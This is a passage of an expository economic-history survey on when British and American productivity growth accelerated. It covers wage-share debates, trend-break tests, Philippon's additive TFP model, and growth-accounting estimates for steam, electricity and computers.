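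Allen agrees that wages would not have stagnated without population growth, but gives capital a larger role in the stagnation. In Allen's model, machines and workers are poor substitutes for each other, and investors accumulate capital slowly, so profits rise at the expense of wages until the capital stock catches up. By Allen's figures, labour's share of national income fell from 55.8% in 1800 to 44.4% in 1860, while capital's share rose from 25.9% to 47.1%.

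Crafts disputes those shares. Allen had adjusted wages for the prices of what workers bought, but calculating their share of national income requires the prices of what they produced. These prices diverged as British exports such as cotton cloth became cheaper. Using Allen's wage data with the prices of what workers produced, Crafts finds that labour's share rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860. The share going to profits was larger than in 1770, but mostly at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 21.8% to 8.5%.

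Some workers still lost badly, such as handloom weavers, whose weekly earnings fell from 276 pence in 1805 to 75 pence in 1830, after the power loom arrived. For workers as a whole, Crafts's correction leaves less for Allen's account to explain. The main alternative wage series grow faster than Allen's, so using them would raise labour's share further and make the pause less severe.

### How far to trust the estimates

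The method assumes that employers paid workers the value of what they added to output. Robinson considers this a very strong assumption for an economy with common fields and customary tenancies, and cites women's wages after the Black Death as evidence against it. Bouscasse and colleagues answer that if employers always underpaid by the same proportion, the estimates of growth would not change. If underpayment slowly declined, the estimates would wrongly include the decline as productivity growth, but they expect the error to be small.

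A change in how much workers were underpaid could be significant compared with growth of 2% a decade. If workers received 80% of the value of their work in 1600 and all of it in 1700, that alone would raise wages by 25%, or about 2.3% a decade. Nobody has shown that underpayment fell that far. Serfdom had collapsed well before 1600, and the researchers chose unskilled building workers because they were relatively free to change employers. The assumption about underpayment still matters more for the slow growth after 1600 than for the faster growth later.

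Other data choices matter less. The results are similar with the wages of farm labourers or skilled craftsmen, and with the lower medieval population figures of Broadberry and colleagues. Allowing for changes in the number of days worked raises the estimates to 3% a decade before 1800 and 6% after 1810. But most of the wage series share the same underlying records. The Hoover Institution's *Comments on When Did Growth Begin?* (2023) also warns about the difference between London and the rest of England, and lists settling the wage question as a task for historians.

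The estimated size of the later acceleration also changed between drafts. The abstract of the first version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), gave growth of 4% a decade from 1600 to 1810 and then "a rapid acceleration". In an essay on another draft, Steinsson put growth at 3% a decade after 1600 and 4% between 1760 and 1860, and called the acceleration minimal. The published figures are 2% and 5%. The starting date of 1600 hardly changed, so it deserves more confidence than any claim about how sharply productivity growth changed around 1810.

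This evidence covers only one country. Holland was probably richer than England in the seventeenth century, so some of England's growth after 1600 may have been catch-up growth.

### Had the transition settled by 1860?

Productivity growth of 5% a decade, or about 0.5% a year, was well above the rate before 1800, but British growth later rose much higher. The table shows the annual TFP growth that Crafts calculated from separate data on output, capital and hours worked.

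| Period | TFP growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.15% |
| 1760–1780 | 0.05% |
| 1780–1800 | 0.27% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.19% |
| 1830–1856 | 0.46% |
| 1856–1873 | 1.34% |
| 1873–1913 | 0.68% |
| 1924–1937 | 0.90% |
| 1950–1973 | 2.44% |
| 1973–1995 | 1.27% |
| 1995–2007 | 1.21% |
| 2007–2016 | −0.29% |

Growth was fastest after 1950, partly because of catch-up. Better schooling also accounts for part of the later figures. After adjusting for changes in the quality of labour, Crafts puts TFP growth at 1.02% a year in 1856–1873 and only 0.10% in 1873–1913.

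Even so, the British economy had plainly not settled into a steady rate of growth by 1860. In the model of Bouscasse and colleagues, steady productivity growth eventually leads to a higher but constant wage, because population keeps growing until it cancels further gains. But population responded so slowly, and land had become so much less important, that by 1860 this long-run wage was more than five times the actual one. Wages could therefore have kept rising for generations even if productivity growth had not sped up any further.

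How much industrialisation appears to have accelerated growth depends on when the comparison ends. In Crafts's unadjusted figures, growth had hardly accelerated by 1830. By 1873, productivity was growing seven times as fast as it had in 1800–1830, but its growth rate fell by about half over the next forty years.

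## Statistical tests for lasting changes in growth

Economists have yearly estimates of income per person for most industrial countries from about 1870, which they can use to test whether growth changed at particular dates. The data start too late to show how steam affected British growth, but they cover the decades in which electricity, motor vehicles and computers spread.

### The steady American trend

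Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, showed how steady US growth had been by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of income per person from 1880 to 1929 and extending it to 1987. The resulting forecast for 1987 was only about 5% too high. Growth averaged 1.81% a year between 1880 and 1929 and 1.75% between 1929 and 1987. If it had risen by half a percentage point after 1929, income per person in 1987 would have been about a third higher.

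Jones concluded that either nothing since 1880 had a large, lasting effect on US growth, or the lasting effects had "miraculously been offsetting". Offsetting effects seemed unlikely, because several things that should have raised growth, according to growth theories of the time, had increased together. For example, the average education of Americans aged 25 and over rose from 9.3 years in 1950 to 12.6 in 1986, without a matching rise in growth.

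The 5% figure makes the result look more precise than it is. Average growth was about 0.1 percentage points higher in 1950–1987 than in 1880–1929, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.69 points to a rise of 1.88. US growth varies so much from year to year that the underlying rate could have changed substantially even though average growth was about the same in both periods.

### How a trend-break test works

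To test for a trend break, a researcher fits a straight line to the logarithm of income and lets its level, slope, or both change in a chosen year. The researcher repeats this for every possible year and keeps the one with the strongest evidence for a break. Even random ups and downs over a hundred years will include some year that looks like a break, so the evidence has to pass a higher threshold than it would for a date chosen in advance.

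The test also depends on whether shocks to income wear off. In some economies, a recession that lowers income by 5% may be followed by unusually fast growth until income returns to its old path. In others, growth may resume from the lower level, so the 5% is lost for good. Economists say income in the second case has a unit root. It can move far from any straight line, and its trend may appear to change even if the underlying growth rate never does.

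Ben-David and Papell (1994), in *The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, tested for both at once. Their equation explains the yearly change in the logarithm of income, y:

change in y = μ + βt + θD + γDt + α × (last year's y) + recent changes in y + error.

Here t is the year, and D is 0 before the break and 1 after it. θ captures a jump in the level, and γ captures a change in slope. If α is zero, the series has a unit root. If α is negative, income tends to return to its trend, and long-run growth is −β/α before the break and −(β+γ)/α after it. For US income per person, they estimated β at 0.0090, γ at 0.0023 and α at −0.54, with a break in 1929. Long-run growth was therefore 0.0090/0.54, or 1.67% a year, before 1929 and 0.0113/0.54, or 2.09%, afterwards.

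### Breaks at wars and depressions

Ben-David and Papell applied this test to 16 countries, using data that mostly began in 1860 or 1870 and ended in 1989. They rejected a unit root for 11 of the 16 series on income per person. After the break, growth in total output roughly doubled, growth in income per person rose on average to nearly two and a half times its earlier rate, and no country moved to a slower path.

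The break dates don't match the arrival of any technology. The breaks came around the Second World War in Japan and most of the continental European countries, around the First World War in Britain, Sweden and Finland, and between 1925 and 1929 in the United States, Canada and Australia. Countries whose incomes fell most at the break tended to have the largest increases in growth afterwards. Ben-David and Papell suggest an explanation from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that upheavals can break up interest groups that had kept resources in inefficient uses. New technology could still have mattered, since a country may adopt it faster once those groups lose power, but the dates alone are not evidence that it did.

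A test that allows only one break tends to place it at a war and miss any later slowdown. *Unit Roots, Postwar Slowdowns and Long-Run Growth* (Ben-David, Lumsdaine and Papell, 2001) therefore allows two breaks. The table gives yearly growth in income per person for some of the countries it covers.

| Country | Break years | Before the first break | Between the breaks | After the second break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
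| United States | 1929, 1955 | 1.77% | 2.13% | 1.85% |
| Britain | 1918, 1945 | 1.12% | 1.13% | 2.13% |
| France | 1939, 1974 | 1.29% | 3.49% | 1.86% |
| Japan | 1944, 1973 | 1.69% | 7.68% | 3.29% |
| Denmark | 1939, 1975 | 1.53% | 2.70% | 1.53% |
| Norway | 1917, 1939 | 1.10% | 3.14% | 3.21% |
| Average of all 16 | | 1.32% | 3.39% | 2.39% |

Denmark looks like a clear case of a level effect, while in Norway growth rose and stayed high. On average, growth after the second break was nearly twice the rate before the first, but in the United States it was only 5% higher (1.85% against 1.77%). Ben-David and colleagues cited this as a reason not to base theories of growth on American experience.

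Papell and Prodan (2014), in *Long run time series tests of constant steady-state growth*, found evidence of a single unchanged trend in the United States and Canada. Three other rich countries had jumps in level but no lasting change in growth. Seven more rich countries and four Asian countries had changes in both level and growth.

### Recovery and catch-up growth

After a war, an economy can grow quickly just by rebuilding. To check whether this explained their results, Ben-David and Papell extended each country's pre-break path and measured growth only after actual income had returned to it, which in France had happened by 1949. In countries with such a recovery period, growth in income per person still averaged more than twice its pre-break rate. The United States and Canada were again the exceptions, and returned roughly to their old paths.

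This check rules out rebuilding as the whole explanation, but not catch-up growth, because a country that has regained its own old path may still be far behind the frontier economy.

Ben-David and colleagues' figures suggest that catch-up growth was important. The 15 countries other than the United States grew by an average of 1.3% a year before their first breaks, compared with 1.8% in the United States, so most of them were falling behind. After their second breaks, they averaged 2.4%, compared with 1.9% in the United States. About half of this 1.1-point increase only brought them up to a rate that the United States had already reached before 1929. The other half was growth above the American rate, which can't continue once a country has caught up. This split is rough because the periods differ between countries, but the increase could have occurred without faster growth at the frontier.

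Growth also slowed over time, as recovery and catch-up would predict. Jones estimated that between 1950 and 1988 the annual growth rate fell by about 0.18 percentage points each year in Japan, 0.15 in Germany and 0.09 in France. Britain's growth rose after the world wars and showed no such downward trend, but Britain was no longer the frontier economy by then, so even this increase may have been partly catch-up.

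Papell and Prodan concluded that transitions of this kind don't drive their results. Ben-David and colleagues were more cautious, conceding that when the data cover a limited number of years, tests on a country's output alone can't distinguish a change in its long-run growth rate from a very long transition.

### How far the results depend on method

The earlier tests test the hypothesis that a series has a unit root and no break against the alternative that it has a break and no unit root. A country's output series could have both. Kejriwal and Lopez (2010), in *Unit Roots, Level Shifts and Trend Breaks in Per Capita Output*, point out that the tests can then reject the unit root by mistake. Kejriwal and Lopez first looked for breaks using methods that work with or without a unit root, then tested for a unit root.

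Kejriwal and Lopez also distinguished jumps in the level of a series from changes in its growth rate. Many researchers had tested for the two together and treated a positive result as evidence that growth had changed. Kejriwal and Lopez simulated 150-year series with a unit root, a single jump of about 4% and no change in the growth rate. A joint test wrongly rejected stability in about 60% of them, compared with the intended 5%. Tests designed to detect only a change in the growth rate also made too many errors, but in most cases only 10% to 20% of the time.

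With data for 19 countries from 1870 to 2006, they still found changes in growth in 13. The United States had one jump in level, in 1945, but its growth rate stayed at 2.06% throughout. British growth rose from 1.11% to 1.78% after 1919, although only one of their two main tests detected the change. They could not reject a unit root in any country, so shocks may be permanent. In that case, a growth rate is hard to estimate precisely even with 137 years of data, and the 95% confidence interval for the American rate runs from 1.07% to 3.05%.

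Russo and Foster-McGregor (2021), in *Characterizing growth instability*, studied 34 countries and allowed up to four breaks. They rejected a unit root in 17, including only four of the 14 developing countries. For those tests, they assumed that shocks follow a normal distribution, in which extreme years are very rare. When they instead drew shocks at random from each country's own history, they rejected a unit root in fewer countries.

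The number of breaks a researcher allows also affects the dates. With up to three breaks, Russo and Foster-McGregor dated the American breaks to 1878, 1929 and 1949. When they allowed a fourth, they also found one in 1996. For France, Ben-David and colleagues put the second break in 1974 and growth after it at 1.86%, while Kejriwal and Lopez put the second break in 1945 and growth after it at 2.96%. The 2.96% figure averages the post-war boom with the slowdown that followed.

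Two findings are fairly consistent across these methods. Most rich countries grew faster after the world wars than before them, and long-run growth in the United States changed little. The exact dates of the changes, the exact growth rates, and the claim that each country moved from one stable growth path to another are much less certain.

### Growth by constant amounts

These studies all treat a constant percentage rate as the normal state of an economy. Philippon argues that total factor productivity (TFP) doesn't behave that way. The usual exponential model is

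A(t+1) = A(t) × (1 + g),

where A is TFP and g is its percentage growth rate. Philippon replaces it with

A(t+1) = A(t) + b,

where b is a fixed amount. Growth is then b/A, which falls as A rises.

Philippon fitted both models to US data for 1947–1983 and used them to forecast TFP up to 2019. The additive forecast was much closer, and the exponential one was too high. If TFP in 1947 is set at 1, it rose by about 0.0245 a year, which was 2.45% growth at first but half that once TFP had doubled. The slowdown in US productivity growth that has long puzzled economists therefore does not appear in this model, because the yearly gain never shrank. In repeated ten- and twenty-year forecasts for 1890–2019, the exponential model's errors were roughly 25% to 60% larger. The additive model also did better in all 23 countries with comparable data.

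The yearly increase in TFP changed a few times. For the United States, a statistical test finds one break, in 1933, though Philippon says it could lie anywhere between the late 1920s and the start of the Second World War. Britain has two breaks, around 1650 and 1830. Philippon had no direct TFP figures for Britain before 1914 and estimated them from income per person, assuming that hours worked per person and capital's share of income were constant. In the table, TFP in 1890 equals 1 for each country, and the growth rates are the yearly increase divided by the level of TFP.

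| Period and country | Yearly increase in TFP | Growth at the start | Growth at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1650, Britain | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1650–1830, Britain | 0.0014 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 1830–1914, Britain | 0.0058 | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 1890–1933, United States | 0.017 | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 1933–2019, United States | 0.057 | 3.3% | 0.7% |

The last row shows how a large acceleration can fade even if the yearly gain doesn't shrink. TFP stood at about 1.75 in 1933, so a yearly increase of 0.057 was growth of 3.3%. With the same increase each year, TFP takes 31 years to double to 3.5, when growth is 1.6%, and another 61 years to double again. Philippon puts the level in 2019 at around 8, where the same increase is growth of 0.7%.

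These figures are slightly inconsistent. Eighty-six yearly increases of 0.057 would raise TFP only to about 6.7, where growth would be nearly 0.9% a year. Reaching 8 would take yearly increases of about 0.073. Growth slows similarly in either case.

Even when TFP rises by the same amount each year, income per person rises by more each year than it did the year before, because capital per worker grows along with TFP. But the percentage growth rate of income per person still tends towards zero, as TFP's does.

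Philippon links the break of the 1930s to electricity and the internal combustion engine, whose gains came decades after their invention. In Philippon's combined model, TFP rises by the same amount each year until a new general-purpose technology resets that amount in proportion to the current level of TFP. The chance of a reset is about 0.5% to 1% a year, or on average one every one or two centuries. After a reset as large as that of the 1930s, starting from a level of 8, TFP would rise by about 0.26 a year instead of 0.057. Philippon leaves open whether such a technology raises the yearly amount permanently or its effect wears off.

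### A Bayesian test of the two models

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, tested the additive model more formally. (Callum Jones is not the Charles Jones who wrote the 1995 paper.) They first gave the exponential model a 90% probability and the additive model 10%. They then used each model to assign probabilities to all possible values of US TFP ten years ahead, based only on the TFP figures available up to the year they made the forecast. When the actual figure came in, they shifted weight toward the model that had given it the higher probability. Both models allowed estimates of trend growth to be revised as new data came in.

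The additive model's weight stayed near 10% until about the 1970s, then rose to almost 100%, apart from a short dip in the 2000s. Over the whole period, its average squared error on ten-year forecasts was less than half the exponential model's. Jones and colleagues got similar results when they let the trend break at unknown dates, and when they forecast five or fifteen years ahead.

The evidence took so long to accumulate because the two models differ little when growth is slow. At 2% a year, they are about 2% apart after ten years. At 0.2% a year, the same gap takes a century to appear. British growth between 1650 and 1830 was about that slow, so data from that period can hardly show whether it was additive or exponential. The acceleration of the 1930s also made American growth look exponential for a while. When Jones and colleagues repeated the test using only the 1909–1949 data from Robert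 Solow's 1957 study, it barely favoured either model.

The results for other countries were similar. They report that the additive model forecast TFP better in 22 of 23 countries. They name Ireland as the exception, but in their table of forecast errors the exception is Greece. For China, where growth took off around 1980, the test was inconclusive.

They also found that professional forecasters' predictions fit the additive model better. This adds less support for the model than it seems to, because forecasters who believed in exponential growth could have made similar predictions by lowering their expected growth rate after disappointing years.

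Jones and colleagues don't claim that the additive model is exactly right, and they accept that they could not reject models in which TFP curves upwards less strongly than in the exponential one. In the abstract of a later version, they call US growth "conditionally additive", a narrower claim than that it has always been additive. Their test is strong evidence against projecting today's percentage growth rate decades ahead. It is much weaker evidence that TFP rises by exactly the same amount each year, because a percentage rate that declined gradually for some other reason would produce similar data.

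### Straight lines between chosen dates

The long historical version of the additive model is easier to criticise. A researcher who can choose where the lines meet can approximate any upward curve with a few straight lines. Philippon acknowledges that he estimated the British breaks from the full record, and notes that someone applying the same methods at the time would not have recognised the 1830 break until about 1850. The model also doesn't predict when a break will come or how large it will be. Nearly all the acceleration since 1650 happens at the breaks, so the model describes growth between them but leaves the acceleration largely unexplained.

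The series also switches from British to American data around 1890. At that time, British TFP was growing by roughly 0.6% a year in Philippon's estimates and American TFP by 1.7%, yet Philippon describes 1830 to 1930 as a single era at the frontier. The British figures are estimated from income, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but a threefold difference at the switch deserves an explanation.

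The date of the American break, 1933, is also a problem because the US economy was then at the bottom of the Great Depression, so part of the growth that followed was recovery. In the 1995 paper, Jones also searched for a single change in the growth rate of US income per person. The best candidate was again 1933, with an increase of 1.6 percentage points, but it was far from statistically significant. Philippon's break is highly significant because the test used yearly amounts of TFP instead of percentage growth in income. The two results don't contradict each other, since a lasting change in one measure need not appear in another.

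The result also depends on how productivity is defined. Philippon finds that yearly gains in TFP are close to constant when TFP includes the effect of better education. Without that effect, the gains appear to shrink somewhat over time, although the decline isn't statistically significant. Future gains may be smaller if schooling can't keep improving as it did in the twentieth century, even if the additive model has been right so far.

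### What a steady growth rate can hide

Even if the American trend was constant, it may have stayed constant only because electricity and computers took over from older technologies that had little left to add to growth, as in the model by Bekar and colleagues.

If new technologies kept growth in US income per person at 2% a year when it would otherwise have fallen to 1.2%, income per person after a century would be 2.2 times what it would have been without them. The 1.2% is a made-up figure, because nobody can observe a United States without electricity. A trend-break test would correctly find no change in growth, even though the technologies had more than doubled income.

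Philippon's estimates allow a similar calculation for TFP. If it had kept rising by only 0.017 a year after 1933, it would have reached about 3.2 in 2019 instead of around 8, and would be growing by about 0.5% a year. If the additive model is right, the difference shows how much the break mattered, but it doesn't isolate the effect of electricity, since other things also changed in the 1930s and 1940s.

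If new technologies kept growth from falling, they would have had to arrive at just the right pace to hold it near 2%, the kind of coincidence that Jones found implausible. But growth may have been less steady than it looks, because the confidence intervals are wide. Semi-endogenous theory also suggests that no coincidence is needed if growing research effort produces new technologies fairly regularly. Electricity and computers would then be part of what produced the 2% growth.

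A long period without a major new technology would help settle the question, but the American record has no clear example. The closest is the gap between 1929, when factories had largely finished adopting electricity, and the early 1970s, when computers began to spread widely. Growth didn't slow for most of that time, which might mean either that it didn't depend on new technologies or that, as Philippon believes, the delayed gains from electricity and the internal combustion engine arrived in those decades.

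## How much steam, electricity and computers added to growth

A trend-break test can show that growth changed, but not which technology changed it. Economists estimate a particular technology's contribution using growth accounting. They measure how much of the technology an economy installed and how quickly its price fell, then calculate how much growth that could have produced. They have made such estimates for steam in Britain and for electricity and computers in the United States. These estimates also help show whether a technology's contribution lasts once it has spread.

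### How to calculate a technology's contribution

The usual formula splits a technology's contribution to labour productivity growth into two parts:

contribution = (share of national income earned by the technology's capital × growth of that capital per worker) + (share of output produced by the industry that makes the technology × TFP growth in that industry).

The first part of the formula covers the gain from giving workers more of the new equipment, and the second covers the gain from making that equipment more cheaply. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel used the formula to study computers in 2000, and Crafts adapted it to steam. He calculated the second part from the falling cost of steam power.

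Crafts's estimate for stationary engines, the kind that powered mines and factories, shows how the calculation works. Between 1870 and 1910, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, and the engines earned about 2.2% of national income. The first part is therefore

0.022 × 3.9 ≈ 0.09 percentage points a year.

Over the same period, the annual cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. With 9.66 million horsepower installed, the saving of £3.9 per horsepower came to about £37.7 million, or 1.84% of national output. Spread over 40 years, that is about 0.05 percentage points a year. In all, stationary engines added about 0.14 points a year.

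Both parts of the formula depend on how large the technology already is. If its capital earns 0.1% of national income, even 20% annual growth in that capital adds only 0.02 percentage points to economic growth.

### Steam's late peak

Crafts revised the steam estimates twice. The table gives steam's contribution to the yearly growth of British labour productivity, in percentage points.

| Period | 2002 paper | 2003 paper | 2004 article |
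|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.008 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.24 (for 1830–1860) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | | 0.21 | 0.31 |

The first column comes from Crafts's *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (2002). The 2003 paper extended the estimates to 1910, and the 2004 article added steamships to the stationary engines and railways. *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth* (Edquist and Henrekson, 2006) reproduces the 2004 article's figures.

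All three versions put steam's contribution close to zero before 1830. *Quantifying the Contribution of Technological Change to Economic Growth in Different Eras* (Crafts 2003) puts British labour productivity growth at about 0.4% a year between 1780 and 1831 and 1.2% between 1831 and 1873. Steam therefore accounted for at most about a twentieth of growth in the early decades and roughly a third at its peak. Crafts (2004) dates that peak to about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

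Steam contributed so little at first because little steam power was in use and its cost didn't fall for decades. The costs below are for a textile mill in an area with cheap coal, in the prices of the time.

| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.0 |
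| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.0 (in 1910) |

In 1830, steam engines made up only about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock. High-pressure engines then cut the cost of steam power, and horsepower grew about sixtyfold between 1830 and 1907. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills had almost half of the roughly 1.67 million horsepower in use, while farms and most services used hardly any.

The length of the delay for steam depends on which engine one counts from. Edquist and Henrekson put it at about 140 years from Newcomen's engine of 1712 and 85 years from Watt's. The delay from the high-pressure engine was 20 to 40 years, no longer than the 40 to 50 years they give for electricity and computers.

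After 1870, steam's total contribution fell from 0.41 to 0.31 points. The fall came entirely from railways, whose contribution dropped from 0.26 points to 0.07, while stationary engines and steamships both added more than before. Railway capital per worker had grown by 22.8% a year in 1830–1850 and 5.9% in 1850–1870, but it grew by only 0.4% a year after that. Britain kept the benefit of its railways, which earned a larger share of national income than ever, but their capital added just 0.01 points to growth because it was barely growing faster than the workforce.

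Steam's contribution to labour productivity growth averaged about 0.3 percentage points a year in both 1830–1870 and 1870–1910, even though overall labour productivity growth fell from 1.2% a year to 0.9% after 1873. Some historians have blamed this slowdown on steam running out of new uses, but Crafts found that implausible, and these later figures support his judgement.

### Electric motors and the redesign of factories

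In the 2002 paper, Crafts also estimated that electricity contributed 0.54 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States between 1899 and 1929, out of a total of 2.15%. Electrical equipment contributed 0.24 points and rising productivity in the electrical industries 0.06. The other 0.24 came from spillovers, which are productivity gains in the factories using electricity beyond what the extra equipment would explain.

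Crafts concluded from these figures that steam had added much less to growth than electricity, and much later. But the steam estimates leave out spillovers. Without spillovers, electricity contributed 0.30 points, less than the 0.41 that Crafts later estimated for steam at its peak. The comparison slightly understates electricity's contribution, because its 30-year average includes years when few factories had electric motors. Steam was certainly slower, but whether it contributed less depends largely on the spillovers.

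The case for large spillovers rests on how factories changed. In a factory powered by steam or water, a single engine or wheel turned long metal shafts, and leather belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. The shafts kept turning even when only a few machines were in use, and one breakage could stop the whole factory. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. Then they gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, an arrangement called group drive. The largest gains came only with unit drive, where every machine had its own motor.

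With unit drive, workers could switch on only the machines they needed, and a fault or alteration in one department no longer stopped the others. Unit drive also made lighter, single-storey factories possible, and materials moved through them faster.

An owner needed a new factory to get all these gains, and it made little sense to abandon an old one that still worked. David and Wright consider this the main reason for the delay before the 1920s. Power had also been expensive until regional utilities built large generating stations and extended their networks. Electricity became much cheaper in real terms during the First World War, and the investment boom of the 1920s gave firms a chance to build new plants. Paul David's 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer* used this history to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity.

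In figures that Edquist and Henrekson collect, TFP growth in American manufacturing surged from 0.3% a year in 1909–1919 to 5.1% in 1919–1929. It sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, as one would expect if they were all benefiting from the same technology. Factories also began to need less capital per unit of output, which is consistent with lighter buildings and faster-moving materials.

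Electricity was not the only cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 the hourly wages of industrial workers were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to use labour more carefully, whatever powered their machines. David found that industries that added more electric motors tended to speed up more, but the added motors explained only about a quarter of the differences between industries. In Britain, where electrification came later, TFP growth in manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% in 1924–1937. David and Wright consider this a similar pattern on a smaller scale.

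Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, are more sceptical about spillovers. They produced new TFP estimates for 38 American industries between 1899 and 1941 that allowed more fully for workers' rising education. They used these to test economist Robert Gordon's claim that a few "great inventions" drove American growth. The inventions fall into four groups: electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals, and communications and entertainment. The industries based on them added 0.27 percentage points a year to TFP growth in 1899–1909 and 0.84 in 1929–1941. Over the whole period, they accounted for about 38% of TFP growth.

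Even that figure is a high estimate, because it counts all the gains in wholesale and retail trade, on the grounds that shops benefited from motor vehicles. Without trade, the share falls to 21%. Bakker and colleagues conclude that spillovers from electricity and the other inventions were not the main source of growth, and give more credit to how readily American firms adopted new methods and replaced old ones. They also warn that economists have no agreed way to measure spillovers.

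### After the factory surge

Total factor productivity growth in manufacturing surged to 5.1% a year in the 1920s but fell to 2.6% in 1929–1941, even though factories kept installing electric motors.

Growth in the economy as a whole held up much better. Bakker and colleagues estimate that TFP in the private economy grew by 1.86% a year in 1929–1941, when much of the service sector was also improving quickly. Official figures, which they consider comparable, give 1.98% for 1948–1960 and 2.21% for 1960–1973. This period of fast growth is the best evidence in the American record for an acceleration that outlasted the spread of one technology. But several technologies were spreading at once, so no one can say how much of the growth was due to electricity.

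The period of fast productivity growth eventually ended. Gordon estimates, in figures quoted by Bakker and colleagues, that total factor productivity (TFP) grew by an average of 1.89% a year between 1920 and 1970 but only 0.64% a year between 1970 and 2014. Most of the computer era so far falls within this slower period.

### The computer surge and its end

Oliner and Sichel counted hardware, software and communications equipment together. The table compares their estimates with those for steam at its peak and for electricity. All figures are in percentage points a year and exclude spillovers.

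| Technology and period | From more equipment | From cheaper production | Total | Labour productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain, 1850–1870 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.41 | about 1.2 (for 1831–1873) |
| Electricity, US, 1899–1929 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 2.15 |
| Computers, US, 1974–1990 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 1.37 |
| Computers, US, 1991–1995 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 1.53 |
| Computers, US, 1996–1999 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 1.45 | 2.57 |

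In an update two years later, Oliner and Sichel raised the contribution to 0.68 points for 1974–1990 and 1.79 points for 1996–2001.

Computers were already contributing more to growth in the 1970s and 1980s than steam ever had. Yet this was the period of the "productivity paradox", when Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Computers accounted for almost half of labour productivity growth in 1974–1990, but growth from other sources was so weak that the total was still low. A technology can therefore make a large contribution to growth without growth speeding up.

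Labour productivity growth in the United States rose by about one percentage point between 1991–1995 and 1996–1999, and computers accounted for roughly two-thirds of the increase. Productivity rose fastest in the industries that made the computer equipment. It also grew strongly in American retailing, wholesaling and finance, but much less so in the same industries in Europe. Labour productivity growth in the European Union fell in the late 1990s, although European firms could buy the same machines.

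As with electric motors, firms seem to have needed time to reorganise. One study that Crafts cites found that TFP growth in computer-using industries was lower while they were investing in the technology and higher some years afterwards.

The surge in US productivity growth lasted about a decade. Output per hour grew by around 3% a year from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, then by about half that over the next ten years, close to its rate before the surge. The slowdown began before the 2008 financial crisis, so the crisis can't fully explain it.

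The contribution of the industries producing the equipment also seems to have shrunk. In Oliner and Sichel's update, TFP growth in these industries added 0.77 percentage points a year in 1996–2001. Bakker and colleagues quote a later estimate of 0.43 points for 1974–2012. If the two sets of figures are comparable, the contribution averaged only about 0.5 points in 2002–2012, and those years include the end of the surge.

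The surge was easy to mistake for a lasting change while it was happening. In a 2003 draft, Jovanovic and Rousseau noted that computers were still spreading and becoming cheaper, and stood by their earlier prediction that growth would be faster in the first half of the twenty-first century than in the 1950s and 1960s. Growth in the century's first two decades was slower than in that earlier period. Gordon had been pessimistic from the start, arguing that computers didn't measure up to electricity.

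A ten-year surge followed by a return to the earlier rate fits a level effect. Growth might have been slower still without computers, but the episode is strong evidence that they had not permanently raised the growth rate by the 2000s.

### What the estimates leave out

These estimates measure how much growth came through a technology, not how much would have been lost without it. If nobody had invented the steam engine, investors would have put their money into something else, such as canals or water wheels, and earned some return. Alexander Field argues that the formula therefore overstates the contribution of new technologies. One can instead assume that the alternative investments would have been just as productive and count only the second part of the formula, as historians do when they calculate the social saving of railways. Steam's contribution in 1850–1870 then falls from 0.41 points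 to 0.21, and that of computers in 1996–1999 from 1.45 to 0.49. Crafts suspects that most economists would choose something in between.

Spillovers could raise the estimates again. Historians who looked for spillovers from steam before 1850 found few. Inventors had designed the main textile machines for other kinds of power, and canals had already allowed cities such as Manchester and Birmingham to grow. Spillovers are more likely after 1850. The Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, supplied smoother power, which made larger factories practical, and steamships allowed countries to specialise more in what they produced best. If steam's spillovers were as large as those Crafts estimated for electricity, steam's peak contribution would rise to about 0.65 points. Spillovers after 1850 would also support the finding that steam's effect came late.

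Poorly measured quality is a bigger problem for comparisons between technologies. Statisticians in the United States adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, so a machine that costs the same but works twice as fast counts as a large price cut. Edquist and Henrekson point out that no consistent quality-adjusted price indexes exist for steam engines or electric motors. In the American data, TFP in electrical machinery grew by 3.5% a year in the 1920s, more slowly than in manufacturing as a whole. But when Edquist adjusted Swedish motor prices for quality, they fell by 4.8% a year relative to other producer prices. With that adjustment, labour productivity in Sweden's electrical machinery industry grew by about 12% a year.

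Adjusting for quality could change the comparison substantially. Electrical equipment earned about 3% of US income. If it was improving by 5% a year in ways that the horsepower figures missed, electricity's contribution would rise by 0.15 percentage points, from 0.30 to 0.45. Crafts estimates that quality adjustment raises the figures for computers by up to 0.2 points. Without it, their contribution for 1974–1990 would be about 0.5 points. The early contribution of computers would then look much like that of electricity, although the surge of the late 1990s would still stand out.

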